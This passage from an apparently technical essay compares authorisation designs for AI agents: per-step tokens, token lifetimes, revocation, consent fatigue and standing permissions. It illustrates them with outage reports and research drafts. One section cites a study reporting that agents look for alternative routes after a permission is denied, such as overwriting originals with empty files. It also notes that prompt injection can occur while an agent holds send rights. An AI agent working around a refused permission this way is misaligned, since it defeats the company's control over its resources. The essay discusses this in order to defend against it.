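A company can reduce the damage by using several issuers. El Helou and colleagues suggest a small virtual issuer for each agent application, with its own rules and a limited set of scopes. This helps only if resources trust each issuer only for its own scopes. The issuers also need separate keys and isolation from one another, or an attacker who breaks into the machine they share may take over all of them.

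Independent records can help investigators find forged tokens. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a design in which a customer signs each authorisation decision with its own key, which the vendor's systems never use, and each log entry is linked to the previous one. A token with no matching decision would then look suspicious. But the log can't stop anyone from using that token, and Muruaga warns that the links don't reveal whether someone has deleted the latest entries. Detecting that requires keeping a copy of the newest link elsewhere.

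Resources can also keep their own access rules. The CRM could look up what Maya may read and reject a forged token that grants more access than that, but it would still accept a forged token that stayed within her permissions.

### Checking each action

Surapani and colleagues argue that the main decision should come when an agent tries to use a tool, because the system can then examine the exact request and the steps that led to it. This follows the old principle of complete mediation. An approval given before the work starts has to cover calls that nobody has predicted. For example, a support agent may write a summary and then decide to email it to another company. *Five Primitives* points out that this action didn't exist a moment earlier, so no policy author could have listed it.

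A check at each action also applies permission changes immediately. Tallam compares checks at the start of a job, at each access and before delivery of the result. A single check at the start is simple but can let an agent keep reading data after the company has restricted it. Checking each access prevents this, but a job may then fail halfway. A check before delivery can stop the result from going out, but only after the agents have done the work.

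Tallam cites Parakhin's analysis of how much a revoked agent can still do. If the agent makes `v` calls a second and its token has `T` seconds left, it can make up to `v × T` more calls. If it must instead get new approval after every ten calls, it can make at most ten more, however fast it works.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) specifies such a check as a function that takes the proposed call, the agent's identity and limits, and the current rules. It allows the call, refuses it or passes it on for review. It uses no language model, so the same inputs always give the same decision. If the rules are unavailable, it refuses the call. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds an optional service that makes the approved call for the agent and retrieves the necessary credential only after approval.

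An issuer could make a separate token for every action. For example, the file agent might ask for a token to read prices.pdf once within the next 30 seconds. The issuer would check current policy for that exact request, much as a gateway would. AgentCap's single-use banking tokens already work similarly. This removes most of the difference between checking when the token is issued and checking when the agent acts. A little time still passes before the agent uses the token, and the resource has to enforce the filename and the single use.

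A larger gap is that tokens can each be correct but together allow too much. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises one purchase. The user's agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item, and both buy one. To prevent this, the issuer has to reserve the purchase in a shared record before it creates the first token, then refuse the second. Forbidden combinations, such as reading and sending, need similar treatment. If the issuer grants a token for each before the agent has used either, a history of completed actions will not reveal the problem.

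Retries can also cause duplicate purchases. If a purchase request times out, the agent may not know whether the purchase went through, and it could use a new single-use token to buy a second item. A shop can recognise a repeated request if both attempts carry the same ID, but the IDs may not match if the agent responds to the timeout by changing the order or trying another tool. Revoking the agent's permission prevents a retry but doesn't cancel an order the shop has already received.

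Action checks are also limited by where they take place. Surapani and colleagues explain that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than a check at the resource, which may have little of that information. Neither check is likely to catch a supplier's false prices in a report that the planner correctly sends to Maya's manager.

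## Costs, and when longer-lived or broader tokens are the better choice

If an issuer decides every token's permissions afresh, agents can work only while the issuer is running and has the right rules. An agent with a broad token that lasts a month needs the issuer only once in that time, so it can keep working through an outage and take unforeseen steps without waiting for someone to write a rule. For some jobs, these advantages are worth the greater damage that a misused token could do.

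### Delay

Suppose Maya's report takes 30 steps in sequence, each with its own token exchange. At 40 milliseconds each, Uber's 99th-percentile figure, the exchanges add 1.2 seconds. This total is pessimistic because the exchanges are unlikely to all be that slow.

Language model calls take much longer than token exchanges. If each step also includes a two-second model call, the job lasts a minute and the exchanges add 2%. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity tokens, reports a test of delegation between agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, the whole process took an average of 2,749 milliseconds, including 2.35 milliseconds to handle the tokens. Resources check these tokens locally, so the figure includes no trip to an issuer, but a 40-millisecond trip would have added about 1.5%.

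The delay matters more when there is no model call between steps. The file agent takes ten seconds to open 500 short documents at 20 milliseconds each. A separate exchange for each document would add 20 seconds and triple the time. One five-minute token for the folder would add 40 milliseconds.

### Outages

If each exchange succeeds with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 succeed is:

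```
0.999^30 ≈ 0.970
```

About 97% of jobs would therefore finish without a failed exchange. Retrying each failed exchange once would fix nearly all the rest, since two independent attempts both fail only once in a million times.

One fault usually affects many exchanges at once, so real outages are not independent. An issuer with 0.1% downtime is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours come in one block, far fewer than 3% of short jobs fail over the year, but every job that needs a token during the block fails, even if it retries immediately.

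AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage of this kind. On 19 October 2025, a fault in the address records of DynamoDB, a database service, caused 88 minutes of errors in the AWS service that issues temporary credentials in the Northern Virginia region. The fault also disrupted the launch of new servers, and the resulting backlog later caused problems in the load balancers, which distribute traffic. Those problems led to another 88 minutes of errors at the credential service the next morning.

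Expiring credentials made the outage longer for some customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse. When the credentials on their machines expired and weren't renewed, an automatic process tried to replace the machines, but new ones were failing to launch. AWS finished restoring these customers' systems more than a day after DynamoDB recovered.

Cloudflare had a similar failure on 12 June 2025 that lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes (Hartman and Desai, 2025, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*). Its Access product, which controls logins to companies' applications, refuses entry when it can't fetch the policy or the user's identity, so every login that depended on a person's identity failed. In one of Cloudflare's DNS services, users with valid tokens could keep working, but nobody could renew a token. Programs that logged in to Access with service tokens were unaffected, which is a good argument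 for giving an essential program a credential that doesn't need frequent renewal.

A faulty policy can stop everything too. Google Cloud also had an outage that day. According to its incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), someone added a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the service that checks requests crashed in every region. According to a copy of the report on Ventrata's status page, Google planned to rebuild this service so that requests could still go through when a check fails. A token issuer can't do this and keep default deny.

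Longer-lived tokens give some protection when the issuer is down. An agent that renews each token halfway through its life always has at least half the lifetime left. To be sure of lasting 88 minutes without an issuer, it would need tokens that last about three hours. A stolen token could then work for 36 times as long as a five-minute one.

### Writing the rules

With 50 agents, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible pairs of caller and recipient. Under default deny, a company writes rules only for the pairs it allows, so if each agent needs to call three others, 150 rules are enough.

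A company may need far more rules about resources. If each of the 50 agents uses four resources for five kinds of task, a separate rule for every combination means 1,000 rules. Grouping agents or tasks reduces the number, but then every agent in a group gets all the access that any one of them needs.

Missing rules are likely to interrupt more work than outages do. If the policy wrongly refuses 1% of requests, and the errors are independent, 26% of 30-step jobs are refused at least once. In practice, a missing rule will usually stop the same kind of job every time, so an administrator can fix it once. But an agent's new plan can require a rule that no earlier job needed and nobody has written. People notice wrongful refusals, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, but someone has to deal with the complaints, and a busy administrator may simply broaden the rule.

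### Long jobs and half-finished ones

Some jobs last longer than any sensible token lifetime. IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), an early draft of the transaction token proposal, gives an expected lifetime of around five minutes. If Maya's researcher has to wait until tomorrow for a supplier's reply, both its own token and the token that came with the planner's call will have expired. Without a valid incoming token, it can't ask the issuer for another.

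A refresh token would solve this, but a thief could steal it, as happened with Drift. The issuer can instead keep a record of the job with an end date, and accept a reference to that record in place of the incoming token. The researcher would still have to prove its identity and pass a fresh policy check, which is useful after a long wait. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message whose recipient changes, or whose approval is withdrawn, before the agent sends it.

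A refusal partway through a task can be worse than one at the start. Suppose Maya asks an agent to move 200 documents to a new folder. The agent copies them all, then asks for permission to delete the originals, and the issuer refuses. An agent with a broad token would have finished the move, but this one leaves the company with two copies of every document, and staff may edit the wrong one.

The agent may also try to get around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents look for alternative paths after someone denies a permission request. In this example, the agent might overwrite the originals with empty files if its write permission allowed that.

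An agent could reduce the risk by asking the issuer, before it changes anything, whether policy would allow the whole plan. It could also make sure it has permission to undo its first steps, and leave the irreversible ones until last. An agent can delete copies it made, but Zhou and Zhang point out that no later action can take back information it has sent outside the company.

### Asking the user once

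If an agent learns that it lacks a permission only when a request is refused, it may interrupt the user each time. People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called consent fatigue. NIST compares it to an attack in which an attacker floods a victim's phone with login requests until the victim approves one. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

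Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. Another group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions.

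The rules decided little in advance because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. So 18 prompts did not make individual approval useless, although hundreds might. Yan also cautions that the groups' systems differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the rules.

Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose that an agent work out all the permissions a job needs and ask once. Their August draft sets out these steps:

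1. The agent fetches a description of each tool it plans to use. The draft adds an optional field that lists the permissions each tool requires, which MCP has no standard way to do.
2. It groups the tools by the issuer that can grant their permissions.
3. For each issuer, it combines the permissions and removes duplicates. If one permission includes another, it may drop the smaller one. A job that needs drive.read, drive.write and calendar.write can ask for only the last two if drive.write includes reading.
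4. The user approves the combined list, and the issuer returns a token that covers all of it.
5. The agent uses this token for the whole job.

The user sees one request per issuer. The job finishes sooner because it doesn't stop for each approval, and it is less likely to fail halfway for lack of a permission. But the agent has to know its plan in advance, so the draft still requires agents to handle refusals during the work.

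One risk Jia and Peng acknowledge is that the agent keeps permissions it no longer needs. During the second step it still has the permissions for the first, and after the last step it has all of them. They recommend exchanging the token for one with fewer permissions after each step and revoking it when the job ends. They also recommend limiting how long refresh tokens last and tying access tokens to the agent's key.

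Shrinking the token removes permissions the agent has finished with, but not those it will need later. Suppose one agent did all of Maya's report:

| Step | One token throughout | Token reduced after each step | Fresh token for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up suppliers | crm.read, files.read, mail.send | crm.read, files.read, mail.send | crm.read |
| Read their documents | crm.read, files.read, mail.send | files.read, mail.send | files.read |
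| Mail the report | crm.read, files.read, mail.send | mail.send | mail.send |

In the middle row, the agent reads outsiders' text while it holds a token that can send mail. Sending is the last step, so the token can't lose that permission before the agent reads the text, when a prompt injection is most likely. Reducing the token also requires an exchange after every step, which brings back much of the traffic that a single token avoids.

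The second risk is that users approve a long list of permissions without understanding it. The draft proposes grouping the permissions by step, and possibly asking users to confirm the risky ones separately. This should make the list easier to read, but a user in a hurry can still approve all of it.

The issuer has to make a fresh decision for each token, but it can do so by consulting the policy, without prompting Maya. In the report's three-agent chain, she makes one request, the issuer makes three decisions about access to resources, and she may see no prompts. The agents need to ask her again only for something she hasn't already approved. Consent fatigue therefore justifies asking users less often, but not giving agents broader tokens.

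### Standing permissions for routine work

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that agents doing routine, low-stakes and easily reversible work can have standing permissions. An agent would qualify through verifiable attributes, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a high enough reputation score. This saves effort and lets agents work together without a new approval each time. For high-stakes work, such as in healthcare, agents would get access only when they need it and for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

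Tomašev and colleagues give drafting an email and flagging a database entry as examples of reversible tasks, and sending an email to an outsider, making a financial trade and deleting a database as examples of irreversible ones. Reading is harder to classify because it changes nothing but may expose a secret. They treat the sensitivity of the information as a separate consideration, so a task can be reversible and still be a poor candidate for standing access.

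The paper proposes this design but reports no test of it. It also acknowledges that an agent can earn a good reputation score by accepting only easy tasks. The design would cancel active tokens along the whole chain if an agent's score suddenly fell or its behaviour looked suspicious, so even standing permissions in this design depend on fast revocation.

A standing permission can be used with short-lived tokens. A policy could always let an agent read public exchange rates, while the issuer still gave it five-minute tokens. The company would avoid repeated approvals but not repeated token exchanges. For a program that fetches those rates at three every morning, it would be reasonable to avoid the token exchanges too by using a long-lived token. A thief with that token would get only public figures, while relying on the issuer each morning could leave the company with yesterday's rates if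 the issuer had an outage.

### Revoking access

A long-lived token is safer if the company can cancel it quickly. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes a delay in Entra ID, Microsoft's token issuer for workplace accounts. After an administrator disables a compromised account and revokes its refresh tokens, an attacker who already has an ordinary access token can keep using it for up to 90 minutes.

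Microsoft reports in *Continuous access evaluation* that it tried the obvious fix, shorter token lifetimes, and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks." This is useful evidence against very short-lived tokens, but Microsoft gives no figures, and it was dealing with programs such as Outlook, which people use directly.

Microsoft instead extended some tokens to as long as 28 hours and had Entra ID notify resources of important events. If an administrator disables Maya's account, Entra ID notifies the mail and file services, which then refuse her tokens. This usually happens almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day, unless an administrator also revokes the user's session. With five-minute tokens and a fresh decision each time, removing Maya from a group would take effect within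 five minutes, provided the issuer's records were up to date.

Both the client and the resource have to support these notifications. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) describes 28-hour tokens as reasonable provided that the applications support the notifications. An agent may use dozens of tools from different companies, and many of those tools won't.

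A status list requires less work from a resource. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) assigns each token a position in a list that the issuer publishes, and the entry there shows whether the token is still valid. At one bit per token, a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression. The draft is in the queue for publication as a proposed standard.

Resources can keep a copy of the list for a period that the issuer sets. The draft's aims, as quoted in comments from the IETF's review, include handling millions of tokens and supporting offline use, and stored copies make both easier. But a resource that keeps its copy for five minutes may accept a cancelled token for five minutes, which is no better than waiting for a five-minute token to expire. Unlike with five-minute tokens, agents don't have to keep returning to the issuer, because one download covers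 every token on the list.

A resource could also check with a central service on every call. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) describes this kind of arrangement as generally more secure, because the service can revoke access, but historically less practical for large, decentralised systems.

| Method | Longest wait after the company revokes access | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
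| Let a five-minute token expire | 5 minutes | The issuer, for every renewal |
| Status list, with copies kept for five minutes | 5 minutes, plus the time to publish the change | Every resource checking the list |
| Microsoft's notifications | 15 minutes for a disabled account | Support in both client and resource |
| Check with a central service on every call | Until the next call | The central service, for every call |
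| Long-lived token with no further check | Until it expires | Nothing |

### Mixed designs

A company can ask for broad approval once and still issue narrow tokens. Maya could approve reading the CRM, reading the supplier folder and sending mail to her manager, all until Friday at 17:00. The issuer would record this as the limit on the job's permissions and create a narrow token for each step. The record outlasts any token, so the approval still applies after the researcher's overnight wait. A thief who copied the record couldn't use it to get access, because it isn't a credential and each agent still has to prove its identity.

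Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, reuse approvals in a similar way at the level of tool calls. Their system, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its MCP tools. When the user approves a call, ConLeash records a boundary with four parts: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call can change. Later calls inside the boundary go ahead without a prompt, but calls outside it prompt the user again. For example, if the user has allowed searches of a sales folder, ConLeash asks again before the agent searches the whole home directory.

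On a benchmark of 984 recorded tool-call sequences that Li and colleagues built themselves, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of overreaching ones, taking 8.2 milliseconds per step. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary (95.5%). Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to ordinary prompts. ConLeash runs on the client, so an attacker who disabled it would escape its limits, but a ceiling in the tokens would still apply.

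Caching for short periods removes many of the exchanges. If the file agent reads 30 documents in two minutes, it can use one token for all of them. An issuer can also reuse a policy decision for a short time, such as 60 seconds. If it issues a five-minute token at the end of that period, the token could remain valid until six minutes after the decision, even if the rule has since changed. The issuer has to store each decision with the user, agent, recipient and task it applies to. Otherwise, Tom could receive a token based on a decision about Maya.

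Another option is to make fresh decisions only for risky actions. Suppose 28 of the job's 30 steps are routine reads from one folder within five minutes, and the other two send a payment and an email. With one token for all the reads and a single-use token for each of the other two steps, the job needs three exchanges instead of 30. This adds 120 milliseconds instead of 1,200, and if exchanges fail independently, 99.7% of jobs finish without a failed exchange, compared with 97%.

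Requiring a fresh decision only for risky actions depends on classifying actions correctly. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, the model matched people's complete set of labels for a tool's actions 69% of the time and their label for its main action 90% of the time. If the model labelled a file-deleting tool as read-only, the agent could delete files without a fresh decision. It is safer to treat a tool as risky until a person has confirmed that it isn't.

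| Condition | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| The agent reads outsiders' text, and the job also involves sending, paying or deleting | Fresh token for each step, within a user ceiling |
| An action is irreversible and costly | Single-use token, with human approval for the most serious cases |
| The agent makes many quick, similar reads | One narrow token, reused for a few minutes |
| The user can approve the plan in advance | One approval as the ceiling, with a separate token for each step |
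| The job lasts for hours or days | Stored approval with an end date, and short tokens that the issuer renews against current policy |
| Agents often lose contact with the issuer | Tokens that their holders can narrow offline, with an expiry long enough for the job |
| Every client and resource supports prompt revocation | Longer tokens, still with narrow permissions |
| The work is routine and reversible, and the data isn't sensitive | Standing permission, with a long-lived token if an interruption would cost more than a theft |
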